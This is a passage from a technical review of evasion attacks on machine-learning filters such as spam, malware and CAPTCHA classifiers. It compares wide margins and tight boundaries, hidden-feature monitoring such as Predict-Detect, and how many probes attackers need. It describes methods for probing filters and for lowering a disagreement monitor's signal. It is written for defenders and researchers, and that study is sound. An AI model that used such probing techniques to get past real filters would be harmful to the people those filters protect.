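| Curved SVM | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Neural network | 0.31–0.34 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.90 | 0.73–0.76 |

Strong regularisation helped every method at ε = 1, and it cut the linear SVM's error rate by a factor of five with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Most of the benefit was gone at ε = 2, and every model misclassified every image at ε = 5. A larger distance to the boundary helps only against an attacker who cannot move the image that far.

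The pattern was similar on Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app. At the weakest attack that Demontis and colleagues tabulated, the weakly regularised linear SVM missed 98% of the malware and the strongly regularised one missed 27%. At the strongest attack, they missed 100% and 95% respectively.

Demontis and colleagues explain the effect with the gradient of the loss, which measures how quickly a model's error grows as the input changes. A small attack of size ε can raise the loss by about ε times the size of this gradient. Strong regularisation makes the gradient smaller. This extends the argument about ‖w‖ to curved boundaries and neural networks, although only as an approximation. Gradient sizes are comparable only within one learning method. The weakly regularised logistic model had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest to evade.

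Attackers who design their attacks on a surrogate instead of the real filter can also benefit from regularisation. Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised surrogates worked better, because their smoother scores led the attacker to changes that also worked on other models. At ε = 2, attacks designed on one set of weakly regularised linear SVMs succeeded 41% of the time on average across the target models, compared with 64% for strongly regularised ones. This advantage comes from regularising the surrogate, so it is not a reason for the defender to stop regularising the filter.

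### Distance, position and volume

An evasion attack always starts on the malicious side, so defenders can gain distance by moving the boundary towards the legitimate data. They can do this by penalising errors on the two classes differently during training. Russu tried this, but it improved security only slightly. He had fixed the false alarm rate at 1%, which left little room to move the boundary.

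When there is a wide gap between the classes, there is much more to gain. In the ten-feature cube from the previous section, legitimate inputs cluster around 0.75 in each feature and malicious ones around 0.25. For a rule that accepts an input if its features add up to more than s, the distance from the malicious centre is

(s − 2.5)/√10

because the features of the malicious centre add up to 2.5. The next table compares four rules.

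| Accept if | Distance from malicious centre | Distance from legitimate centre | Share of cube accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| first feature above 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| sum above 5 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 50% |
| sum above 6 | 1.11 | 0.47 | 14% |
| every feature between 0.6 and 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.0006% |

Random guesses get past the first two rules equally often, but an attacker who starts at the malicious centre has to travel three times as far to get past the second as the first. Anyone who judges filters by their accepted region alone will miss this difference.

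Moving the boundary from a sum of 5 to a sum of 6 narrows the margin, because the boundary is now closer to the legitimate data, but it makes the filter harder for both kinds of attacker to evade. The distance from the malicious centre rises to 1.11, and the accepted share falls to 14%. The change adds practically no false alarms, since the boundary is still more than nine standard deviations from the average legitimate sum. An SVM would still place the boundary at 5, because it doesn't account for the fact that only one class attacks.

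The last two rules are equally far from the malicious centre. The nearest corner of the box has a value of 0.6 for every feature, so its features add up to 6. A minimal-change attacker would find the two filters equally hard to evade, although one accepts about 23,500 times as much of the feature space as the other.

The protection also depends on how hard each change is for the attacker. Under the first rule, the attacker only has to change one feature by 0.25. Under the sum-above-6 rule, they have to change at least five, because no feature can rise by more than 0.75. But if the attacker can shift every feature slightly as easily as shifting one, the sum-above-5 rule loses its advantage over the first rule, since a shift of 0.25 in each feature gets past either.

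Researchers who argue that distance from the boundary protects a classifier don't necessarily want it to accept a large region. *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016) recommends settings that make an SVM's curved boundary enclose the legitimate data better. For the kernels in the paper, the score far from all training data approaches the constant b, so the sign of b determines whether the filter accepts or rejects everything there. In tests on PDF malware, the adjusted SVMs caught more attacks than the standard version.

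### Minimum and average margin

The margin depends on the training points nearest to the boundary, which may be a handful out of thousands. An attacker can start from any malicious input, so a typical malicious input's distance from the boundary may be a better measure of security. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, therefore distinguish the minimum margin, the margin in the usual sense, from the average margin, the mean distance to the boundary over all the data. They argue that ordinary training increases the minimum margin and in doing so reduces the average margin.

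Their simplest experiment used logistic regression to tell handwritten zeros from ones. A straight boundary can separate these perfectly, and for such data Soudry and colleagues had proved that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, turns the boundary towards the one a strict SVM would find. The minimum margin did rise throughout training, but the average margin dropped sharply after the first few passes through the data. It kept falling even after the classifier stopped making training errors, and the smallest changes that could fool the classifier became harder to see.

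This happens because the loss depends less and less on images the classifier already gets right easily. Early on, all the images influence the boundary about equally, so it is roughly perpendicular to the line between the average image of a zero and the average image of a one. Later the few hardest images have the most influence, and the boundary turns so that it is farther from them and closer to most of the others.

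This complicates the case for wide margins, because the method that maximises the margin in the strict sense can make evasion easier for most inputs. In the experiments by Demontis and colleagues, strong regularisation probably increased the distance of typical inputs from the boundary, not that of the nearest ones, since a strongly regularised SVM can leave some training points very close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

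Wu and Yu note that the two quantities need not conflict on a highly symmetric dataset. The ten-feature cube is one example. To see whether the trade-off can be avoided on real data, they trained networks with an extra term that rewards a larger average margin. In a small network for handwritten digits, the average margin rose from 0.80 to 1.41. Its robust accuracy, which is its accuracy when an attacker may alter each input within a limit, rose from 49% to 81% with a limit of 1.0. Its ordinary accuracy fell from 98.2% to 96.0%.

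The results for their larger digit network are less convincing. After the same treatment, it reportedly had an average margin of 1.40 and a robust accuracy of 97% for changes of up to 2.0. These figures can't both be right, because if 97% of the images need a change of more than 2.0 to be misclassified, the average margin must be at least about 1.9. Wu and Yu estimated distances with an approximate lower bound, so 1.40 may be too low. The attack may also have missed changes that would have fooled the network.

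Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers*, constructed a case where a classifier with a wide margin makes errors even without an attack. Half of the inputs lie far from the boundary, at (10, 0) for one class and (−10, 0) for the other. The rest lie nearer, at (1, 2) or (1, −2) for the first class and (−1, 2) or (−1, −2) for the second. Suppose a small training sample contains (1, 2) and (−1, −2) but neither of the other two near points. The SVM then fits its boundary to the near points in the sample, with a margin of 2.24, and misclassifies a quarter of all future inputs. Adding a reward for the average margin gives the distant points some influence, which turns the boundary, reduces the margin to 1.34 and eliminates the errors.

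Under attack, the second classifier does better than the first for changes smaller than 0.63 but worse for changes between 1.34 and 2.24. For larger changes, the two perform equally at first, and then the second does better again. Even on such simple data, which boundary is safer depends on how large a change the attacker can make.

### When stability hides a real difference

Everything so far assumes that a small change to an input doesn't change its true label. If a change turns a legitimate input into a malicious one, a filter that still labels it legitimate is wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to this failure in 2019 and called it excessive invariance. They allowed changes of any size and looked at whether a network's internal features stayed the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues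 limited the size of the change and looked at the final label instead.

An evader might therefore start with a legitimate input and make the smallest change that serves their purpose, instead of disguising something malicious. For example, they might replace only the bank account number on a genuine invoice. A filter that assigns the same label to everything within a wide radius of genuine invoices will accept the altered one.

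Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives the input x a different true label. If a classifier keeps its label constant over a larger radius around x, it must get some inputs wrong. If the radius is smaller, an attacker may still be able to fool the classifier with a larger change that doesn't affect the true label. No single radius avoids both errors when some harmless changes are larger than some meaningful ones, which is common in photographs. In one of their examples, a change that replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple has the same ℓ2 norm as random noise that a viewer can hardly see.

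To test this, they tried to change handwritten digits just enough that people would read them differently. For each original image, their program found the most similar training image of another digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then altered the original towards that image within a fixed limit. In one version the program altered as few pixels as possible, and in the other it could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They made 100 images of each kind, and one of the researchers also altered 50 by hand with an image editor. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

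People nearly always agreed on the unaltered digits. The attack that changed only a few pixels succeeded for 55 of 100 images, and its successes changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the program succeeded 21% of the time and the researcher 26%. With changes of up to 0.4, the program succeeded 37% of the time and the researcher 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues then gave several classifiers the altered images that people had labelled differently from the originals, and counted how often each classifier agreed with the new human label. On the images with few altered pixels, an undefended network agreed 80% of the time. The defended models agreed between 27% and 58% of the time, and the one that agreed least had been among the most robust to changes in a few pixels. For changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the undefended network agreed only 33% of the time,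 but two of the defended models never did. The undefended network agreed most often in every comparison, though some of these percentages are based on only a few dozen images.

Zhang and colleagues had proved that their classifier would keep the correct label on at least 87% of the test images, whatever an attacker did within a limit of 0.4 per pixel. The model kept the original label on 96% of the 100 images that the program had altered within this limit, so the guarantee held. But it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of these images, and on only 12% of the images altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it rested on the assumption that no change of this size could turn one digit into another.

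A limit of 0.4 is very generous, since 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A smaller limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models to withstand changes of different sizes, using adversarial training (training on attacked inputs). The larger the limit, the less often the model agreed with people on the altered digits, but even models trained for limits below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network.

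Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal any of this, because the altered digits don't resemble anything in the dataset. Its images are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, which makes some crude features unusually reliable. For example, the number of bright pixels is a good indicator of whether an image in this dataset shows an eight, and it remains so after changes of 0.4 per pixel. A model can therefore score well and appear very robust while making little use of the digit's shape. Training on rotated and shifted copies brought the models closer to the human labels, but those trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

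A better measure of distance would solve the problem in principle if it always placed inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had it could classify a new input perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

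## The case against tight boundaries

Critics of tight boundaries accept that a filter that encloses the legitimate data tightly leaves a free-search attacker few attacks to find. They object that these few closely resemble legitimate inputs, so the defender has trouble noticing them and may be unable to retrain the filter to stop them.

Sethi and colleagues make this case most fully. They compare a filter to a museum vault, which needs an alarm as well as thick walls because somebody will eventually get in. Most research on secure classifiers tries to make the filter hold out longer, but in their view a defender should also care about how quickly they can detect an attack and repair the filter.

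The value of recovery depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. A spam filter that fails for a day and then recovers has still blocked most spam. For a malware filter in a hospital, recovery may come too late, since a single malicious file can be enough to encrypt the patient records.

### Data nullification

The worst case for a defender who hopes to recover is data nullification, which *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) introduced. In this attack, malicious inputs overlap legitimate data so closely that retraining on the same features cannot separate them.

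Suppose a spam filter checks whether an email greets the recipient by name and whether it comes from a known sender. The only legitimate training example has both properties, the only spam example has neither, and the filter accepts any email with at least one of them. If a spammer gets through by only greeting the recipient by name, the defender can retrain the filter to require a known sender. If the spammer gets through by only faking a known sender, the defender can require the greeting instead. But if the spammer does both, their emails have the same features as the legitimate example, and no rule based on these two features can accept one and reject the other.

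Sethi and colleagues use an abstract version of this example. If the spammer picks one of the three options at random, the defender can recover two times out of three. If the filter had required both properties from the start, every successful spammer would have had to fake both, and the defender could never have recovered by retraining.

The spam and the legitimate email may still look different to a person. They match only in the features the filter measures, so the defender has to invent new features and collect new training data, which is slow and expensive. The attack is also harder to detect, because many monitoring systems work by detecting changes in the incoming data, and an attack that copies legitimate inputs changes the data very little.

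Kantchelian and colleagues studied how a filter can keep up with attackers over time. Baqazi's *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, a presentation about their paper, lists two of their proposals. The first is to train separate classifiers for different families of malware, which limits the impact of any single campaign. The second is to make the system responsive, so that once someone labels an important example, the system classifies it correctly from then on. Data nullification defeats the second proposal because the same list of features would need two different labels.

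### Ten yes-or-no features

Sethi and colleagues take the argument further with the yes-or-no features from earlier, where the only legitimate example is all yeses and the only malicious one is all noes. They calculate the probability that a rule accepts a random input, and also what they call adversarial certainty, which is the probability that an accepted input is the legitimate example itself. For a fixed rule, adversarial certainty is 1 divided by the number of inputs the rule accepts.

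With ten features, the two quantities work out as follows.

| The filter accepts an input if | Inputs accepted | Chance of getting in | Attacker's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| one particular feature is a yes | 512 | 1/2 | 1/512 |
| all ten are yeses | 1 | 1/1024 | 1 |
| at least one is a yes | 1,023 | 1023/1024 | 1/1023 |
| more than half are yeses | 386 | 386/1024 | 1/386 |
| five features, picked at random each time, are all yeses | 32 each time | 1/32 | 1/32 |

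The row for the majority vote differs from the published table, which gives a chance of 1/2 and a certainty of 1/2ᴺ⁻¹ for N features, with a footnote that this holds when N is even. It actually holds when N is odd, because an even number of features allows ties. With ten features, 252 of the 1,024 inputs have exactly five yeses, so the filter accepts 386 inputs (about 38%) if it rejects ties and 638 if it accepts them. The correction doesn't change the argument, since the majority vote still leaves the attacker very unsure where the legitimate example is.

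The rule that requires ten yes answers is the hardest to evade, but an attacker who evades it has found the legitimate example. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a more restrictive classifier can be a bad strategy.

The same numbers also support a different conclusion, that tightening the rule only blocks attacks that are not lookalikes and doesn't produce any extra lookalikes. In every row, the chance of getting in multiplied by the certainty is 1/1024. This product is the probability that a random input gets in *and* matches the legitimate example, and it is the same for all the rules because they all accept that example. An attacker who keeps submitting random inputs needs 1,024 attempts on average to hit the legitimate example under either the one-feature rule or the ten-feature rule, but under the one-feature rule about 511 other attacks also get through on the way.

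The looser rule helps only if the defender responds to the early attacks that succeed. An attacker who can already get in has little reason to keep searching for the legitimate example, so a defender who notices the first crude attacks can retrain while the attacker still knows little. If nobody notices for months, the looser rule has only let more attacks in.

A less naive attacker also learns more from some loose rules than the table suggests. One such rule accepts any input with at least one yes. The attacker submits ten noes, which the filter rejects, then tries a single yes on each feature, which the filter accepts every time. After these 11 probes, the attacker knows that a yes counts as legitimate for every feature and can guess that ten yeses would look most legitimate. The same probes against the one-feature rule reveal one feature and nothing about the other nine. The one-feature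 rule protects the legitimate example because it ignores most of the features, not because it accepts many inputs.

### One-class and two-class filters under attack

Sethi and colleagues ran Anchor Points attacks against a one-class SVM and a linear SVM trained on both classes. Besides the effective attack rates given earlier, they measured what they call data leak, the share of attack inputs that a one-class SVM trained on the legitimate training data accepted as legitimate. A high data leak means that the attacks look like the data the defender would need for retraining.

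They don't specify whether this is a share of all attacks or only of the successful ones. The second reading fits better, because in one case the data leak was 0.67 although the defender, a one-class classifier, accepted only 4% of the attacks. If so, multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of how many lookalikes got in per attack sent, which the last column shows.

| Data | Defender | Effective attack rate | Data leak | Lookalikes let in |
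|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 features | one-class | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| | two-class | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic, 10 features | one-class | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| | two-class | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAPTCHA (mouse movements) | one-class | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| | two-class | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The data leak was much higher for the one-class defender every time, as critics of tight boundaries would expect. The difference is partly an artefact of the measure, since attacks that have evaded a one-class SVM will tend to evade another.

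With ten synthetic features, however, the tight filter probably let in fewer lookalikes than the loose one, about 3 per 100 attacks compared with 10, because it let in so few attacks of any kind. The tight boundary did worst on the CAPTCHA data, where it stopped only 12% of the attacks, and those that got through were far more likely to resemble legitimate data than the ones that got past the two-class filter.

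Three datasets, two of them artificial, are limited evidence. Sethi and colleagues left out their other datasets because they couldn't train an accurate one-class classifier on them.

### Adversarial margin density

Because data leak depends on having a good one-class classifier, Sethi and colleagues designed a second measure, adversarial margin density (AMD). It uses an ensemble E of 50 linear SVMs, each trained on the defender's original data with a random half of the features. Let A be the set of attacks that the deployed filter accepted. Then

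AMD = (number of x in A with |p(legitimate | x) − p(malicious | x)| ≤ θ) / (number of x in A)

where p is the share of the ensemble's votes for each label. With θ = 0.5, an attack counts if no more than 37 of the 50 members agree about it. "Margin" here means the region where the members of an ensemble disagree.

The idea is that an attacker who has imitated only some of the features will fool the members that rely on those features but not the rest. A defender can monitor the resulting disagreement without true labels. An attacker who has imitated every feature fools all the members, so a high AMD favours the defender. AMD was 0 on all three datasets for the one-class defenders, and 0.85, 0.28 and 0.14 for the two-class defenders, in the order of the table.

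But a low AMD doesn't prove that the attacks look legitimate. In the ten-feature cube from the earlier sections, the corner where every feature equals 1 lies far from all the legitimate data, yet almost all linear classifiers would label it legitimate. An attack there wouldn't add to the AMD, although a simple check of each feature's normal range would catch it. The published figures suggest that many of the successful attacks could also have been easy to separate from legitimate data. Against the two-class filter for the CAPTCHA data, 86% of the successful attacks fell outside the region of disagreement, but the data leak was only 1%. For the ten synthetic features, the corresponding figures were 72% and 10%.

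Sethi and colleagues next asked whether an attacker could lower the AMD on purpose. In their high-confidence version of the Anchor Points attack, the attacker explores as before, then trains an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs on the probes and the filter's responses. The attacker discards every probe on which fewer than 90% of the SVMs agree and builds the final attacks from the rest. These added steps need no extra access to the filter.

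The defender in this test used a type of ensemble that researchers often recommend as robust. Across five datasets, the filtering lowered the AMD by 0.38 on average. On the CAPTCHA data, the AMD fell from 0.19 to 0.002, so a defender who watched only for disagreement would have noticed nothing. The attacks also became slightly more successful, with effective attack rates of 99.9% on every dataset.

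This result extends the objection beyond tight boundaries, since the ensemble has a large accepted region. Its problem is that it uses all the informative features and its answers reveal how each one matters. Sethi and colleagues therefore criticise informative models in general, with the one-class classifier as the extreme case.

### Keeping informative features in reserve

Their remedy is to train the deployed filter on only some of the informative features. The system still collects the others, but they never affect its answers, so an attacker can't learn what they are for by probing it. These reserved features are meant to help the defender notice an attack and recover from it, but they don't make evasion any harder.

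Sethi and colleagues tried this by removing a random half of the features, training the ensemble on the rest, and running the high-confidence attack. They also trained a second model on only the removed features and checked how many of the attacks would have got past it.

| Data | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, half the features | AMD, all features | AMD, half the features | Attacks that pass the hidden-feature model |
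|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 67% |
| CAPTCHA | 100% | 100% | 0.002 | 0.075 | 65% |
| Phishing pages | 93.1% | 89.4% | 0.19 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 0.22 | 0.65 | 32% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 32% |

The AMD rose in every case, by 0.28 on average. About 99% of the attacks got past the deployed filter, as they had when it used all the features.

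Sethi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal because it was always below five percentage points. That description is generous, since the error rate for the digits 1 and 7 rose from 0.5% to 5.1%, about ten times as many mistakes on ordinary inputs. The synthetic and CAPTCHA data showed no loss of accuracy, but they also had the lowest AMD and the most attacks that got past the hidden-feature model.

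The last column shows a weakness in the remedy. A defender who responded to an attack by switching straight to the hidden-feature model would still let in between a third and two thirds of the attacks. The ten-feature cube shows how this can happen. Suppose five features are hidden and the hidden model uses a boundary halfway between the classes. This model also accepts half of the possible inputs, so an attacker who fills in those five features at random gets past it half the time.

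A tight boundary would work far better here. If the hidden model required all five features to lie between 0.6 and 0.9, random values would pass with a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 412, and only about 1.3% of legitimate inputs would fail. The attacker never gets an answer from this model, so they learn nothing from its tightness. At least in this simple case, the danger comes from letting an attacker probe a boundary that depends on every feature.

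### Predict-Detect

Sethi and Kantardzic built a complete system on this idea, called Predict-Detect. It splits the features between a prediction model, which gives all the answers that users and attackers receive, and a hidden detection model. To make both models accurate, it ranks the features by how well each one separates the two classes and assigns them alternately to the two models.

Normally the two models agree on nearly every input. An attacker who has learned to fool the prediction model will often fail to fool the detection model, so an attack shows up as a rise in disagreement. The system keeps a running average,

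PDₜ = λ·PDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)·Dₜ

where Dₜ is 1 if the models disagree on input t and 0 if they agree. With λ = 499/500, each new input contributes 0.2% of the average. If PDₜ moves more than three standard deviations from its normal value, the system suspects an attack and asks a person to label the next 500 inputs. If the accuracy on these has dropped significantly, it retrains both models on them. Otherwise it treats the episode as a false alert. People therefore label inputs only when something looks wrong.

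In the main experiment, Sethi and Kantardzic simulated streams of 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. After the first 1,000 inputs, the attacker began mixing probes in with the ordinary malicious inputs, at a rate of 5%. The high-confidence attacks started after 10,000 inputs. A longer experiment had five such cycles, and the attacker probed the retrained filter afresh each time. The table averages the published accuracies over four datasets.

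| Method | Accuracy, one attack | Inputs labelled | Accuracy, five attacks | Inputs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 72.3% | none | 53.4% | none |
| Monitor an ensemble's region of disagreement | 72.1% | none | 61.3% | 0–2% |
| Predict-Detect, same split after retraining | 91.2% | 2.5–5% | 92.2% | 5–7% |
| Predict-Detect, new split after retraining | 93.6% | 2.5% | 93.9% | 5% |
| Label everything | 95.7% | 100% | 95.8% | 100% |

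Predict-Detect recovered after every attack and came within a few points of a system with a label for every input. The method in the second row, from *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, missed the attack in every stream that contained a single attack. But the comparison favoured Predict-Detect, because the simulated attacker had discarded exactly the kind of inputs that the other method counts, while no attacker in the experiments tried to evade Predict-Detect.

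Attacks also rarely make up half of all inputs, and Sethi and Kantardzic tested rarer attacks on the synthetic data. When attacks are rare, a random sample of inputs to label contains few of them, so the system has few examples to learn from. They therefore used up to half of the labelling budget on inputs where the two models disagreed. With 5% of the stream malicious and only 25 inputs labelled, this raised the share of attacks among the labelled inputs from 4% to 48%. The F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

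The system also needs two separate sets of features that can each classify accurately. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on five security datasets by splitting the features in two and measuring the accuracy of the weaker half. Accuracy fell slightly for CAPTCHA (99.9% to 99.8%), two spam datasets (96.2% to 95.9% and 97.5% to 96.7%) and a dataset of network connections (98.1% to 97.1%). For phishing pages, it fell from 96.3% to 92.1%. The system can hide fewer features, but with only 10% of them in the detection model, it raised two alerts instead of one on the phishing data and three on the digits. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding between a quarter and a half of the features.

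### Does it depend on secrecy?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Sethi and colleagues cite this rule against defences that try to hide everything about a filter. They argue that their own remedy does not directly violate it, because the attacker may know every feature the system collects and is misled only about which ones matter.

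This defence is weaker than it sounds. An attacker who knows that the defender uses Predict-Detect can find the hidden features by elimination, since they are among the features that never change the filter's answer. Probing can't show the attacker what legitimate inputs look like in those features, but a few examples of legitimate data can. Spammers receive real emails themselves, and if they copy all the features of one, they copy the hidden features too.

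Researchers have studied attackers with this kind of knowledge for years. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* considers one who doesn't know the filter's scores and works from an approximation of the filter. Even if the approximation is very good, inputs that only just fool it will often fail against the real filter, so the attacker has a reason to go well past the boundary, whatever the filter. The attack by Biggio and colleagues also pulls inputs towards known legitimate examples. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that a single parameter controls this pull, and the higher it is, the more the attack resembles the class it imitates. Neither technique depends on a tight boundary. An attacker with legitimate examples to copy can also produce lookalikes against a loose filter, if the attack still works once it looks legitimate.

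Hidden features are therefore most useful when the legitimate data are private. For instance, outsiders may have no examples of how a bank's customers move the mouse on its login page, and would have to learn this by probing.

Kerckhoffs's rule allows a system to have a secret key, partly because its owner can replace the key if it leaks. The choice of hidden features is harder to replace. Every new split moves some of the hidden features into the prediction model, where an attacker can study them. If each split put a random half of the features there, the probability that a given feature had been exposed at least once would be 75% after two splits and 97% after five. Sethi and Kantardzic recognise that an attacker could collect information over several cycles, and advise keeping the old split while it still gives good accuracy. In their experiments, accuracy was about two percentage points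 lower with the old split than with a new one.

### Later evidence

No other research group appears to have published a replication of Predict-Detect, but several later works bear on its claims. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) compared commonly used detectors of changes in data and found that published rankings can change substantially under more careful evaluation. This is a reason to give little weight to Predict-Detect's lead over a single rival in its creators' own simulation. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) shows how to construct data streams that change without triggering common detection schemes. An attacker with enough control over the stream might also evade a disagreement monitor, for example by raising disagreement slowly.

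*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside test of the general idea, though it doesn't involve hidden features. It examines attacks on a malware classifier combined with a separate change detector called CADE. Larger alterations to a malicious file generally made it more likely to fool the classifier. But they also pushed the file further from the centre of the harmless files in the detector's internal representation, so fewer attacks succeeded against the detector. A second model that measures something different can therefore make attacks harder. This one does so by checking how close an input is to legitimate data, much as a tight boundary would.

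Alex Kantchelian, who led the 2013 paper on adversarial drift, later worked on making classifiers harder to evade. The thesis *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines* proposes a classifier designed to have a wide margin, with a boundary made of several flat faces, like the surface of a cut gem. On a standard test with handwritten digits, it was about as hard to evade as a classic neural network.

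## What the attacker is free to change

Researchers who defend wide margins usually assume the attacker must preserve a given input, while those who worry about large accepted regions assume the attacker can use any input. Which group is right about a particular filter depends on what its attackers can change without defeating their own purpose.

### The cheapest accepted input

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, describe both attackers with a single idea. They give the attacker a cost function a(x), which measures how much worse it is to send the input x than the input the attacker would ideally send. The minimal adversarial cost of a filter is then the lowest cost of any input it accepts:

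MAC = minimum of a(x) over all inputs x that the filter accepts

They mostly study costs of the form

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ × |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|

where xᴬ is the ideal input and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. For a spammer, xᴬ is the email with the best sales pitch. Removing the product's name from it would probably cost more than removing most other words.

In the spam filter from the first section, each "cheap" adds 0.8 to the score, each link adds 0.4, and the filter rejects any message that scores zero or more. The spammer's ideal message contains "cheap" three times and two links, and scores 1. If every change costs 1, the minimal adversarial cost is 2, because no single change is enough but misspelling "cheap" twice is. Now suppose that a misspelling costs 3 and dropping a link still costs 1. Dropping both links leaves a score of 0.2, so the lowest-cost way past the filter is to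 misspell one "cheap" and drop one link. The minimal adversarial cost is now 4, twice what it was, although the boundary has not moved.

At the other extreme, every accepted message could be equally good for the spammer. Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker already has one accepted input, so in this case the attacker needs no probes. This is free search, and the distance to the boundary does not matter. In practice, the attacker may still have to find a first accepted input, or a supply of different ones to get around a blacklist, and this is easier when the accepted region is large.

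Many attackers fall between these extremes, because they can change some features freely and others not at all. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) weights each feature by how undesirable it is for the attacker to change it, and covers both cases by allowing weights of zero and infinity. Infinite weights are easy to handle, since the attacker leaves those features alone. Zero weights are harder, because an accepted input that differs from the ideal one only in free features would suit the attacker just as well, but it could lie arbitrarily far away in any direction, so no search is certain to find it.

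### How many probes it takes

A wide margin increases the minimum change an attacker must make to a malicious training example to get it accepted. For linear filters, it doesn't make that minimum change hard to find, which limits the protection it gives.

Lowd and Meek give a method for features that can take any numerical value. The attacker starts with a rejected message and changes one feature at a time to match an accepted message. When the filter's answer changes, the last feature altered must have nonzero weight. The attacker adjusts this feature until the message is a known distance from the boundary, then measures how far each of the other features has to move before the answer changes again. These distances give the relative weights. The attacker then goes back to the ideal message and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

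Nelson and colleagues found a method that doesn't need the weights. It works on any filter whose accepted or rejected region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. This includes linear filters, for which both regions are convex, and many filters with curved boundaries.

Suppose the rejected region is convex and the attacker measures the total change to a message by adding up the changes to all its features (the ℓ1 norm). The messages within a total change of C form a diamond around the ideal message. Each corner changes one feature by C, either up or down, so D features give 2D corners. If the filter rejects every corner, it also rejects everything inside the diamond because the rejected region is convex, so evasion requires a total change of at least C. If the filter accepts a corner, the attacker can evade it with a total change of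 C. The attacker can then repeat the test with new values of C to narrow the range that contains the smallest change needed.

With L such rounds, the method takes at most 2 × D × L probes, and about half as many for a linear filter. The Spambase emails have 57 features. If the attacker knows the minimal cost to within a factor of 100 and wants to get within 10% of it, six rounds are enough. Six rounds take at most 684 probes, or 342 against a linear filter, which is fewer than the 1,000 that Sethi and Kantardzic gave their simulated attacker. An attacker who knew the cost only to within a factor of 10,000 would need one more round. A wider margin therefore raises the minimal cost of evasion but hardly lengthens the search for it.

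The number of probes depends heavily on which region is convex and on how the attacker measures changes:

| Convex region | Measure of change | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | sum of changes (ℓ1) | roughly proportional to D |
| Rejected | straight line (ℓ2) | exponential in D in the worst case |
| Accepted | either | at most about D⁵ |

Nelson and colleagues proved that, with D features, any method that always gets within 10% of the minimal straight-line distance needs at least 5.76^((D−2)/2) probes in the worst case, which is about 1,100 for 10 features and about 8 × 10²⁰ for 57. The worst case is a curved boundary. If the filter is linear, an attacker can estimate its weights as Lowd and Meek do and then calculate the shortest path across the boundary.

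The last row covers one-class classifiers that draw a sphere around the legitimate data. Testing corners doesn't work here, because the diamond can touch the accepted region in the middle of one of the diamond's faces. Nelson and colleagues instead sample points at random from the accepted region and repeatedly cut away the part farther from the malicious input. With 57 features, D⁵ is about 600 million, but this is only an upper limit for one general method, so it is weak evidence for tight boundaries. An attacker with one legitimate example can do much better against the box from the earlier sections, which accepts an input if every feature lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Starting from that example, they can move each feature towards its malicious value until the filter rejects the result. The features don't affect each other, so one short search per feature finds the accepted input closest to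 the malicious one.

Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in an email, make the attacker's task harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change a linear filter's output is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But when all changes count equally, their algorithm always finds an accepted message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

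They tested this on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. The simulated attacker could add or remove any of 23,000 English words. Half of the successful runs needed no more than 23 changed words against the first filter and 10 against the second, and the number of changes was typically within 17% of the minimum. But the median number of probes was 261,000 for the first filter and 119,000 for the second. Restricting the attacker to 1,000 random words cut these medians to 23,000 and 9,000 but required a few more changed words. In 16% and 28% of the runs, respectively, the attacker failed because it never found a first feature that mattered.

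Each probe is an email to a test account, so an attack that is efficient in theory can still be conspicuous. Lowd and Meek designed their algorithms to be easy to analyse, and expected that knowledge of spam would considerably reduce the number of probes.

### Using few features or many

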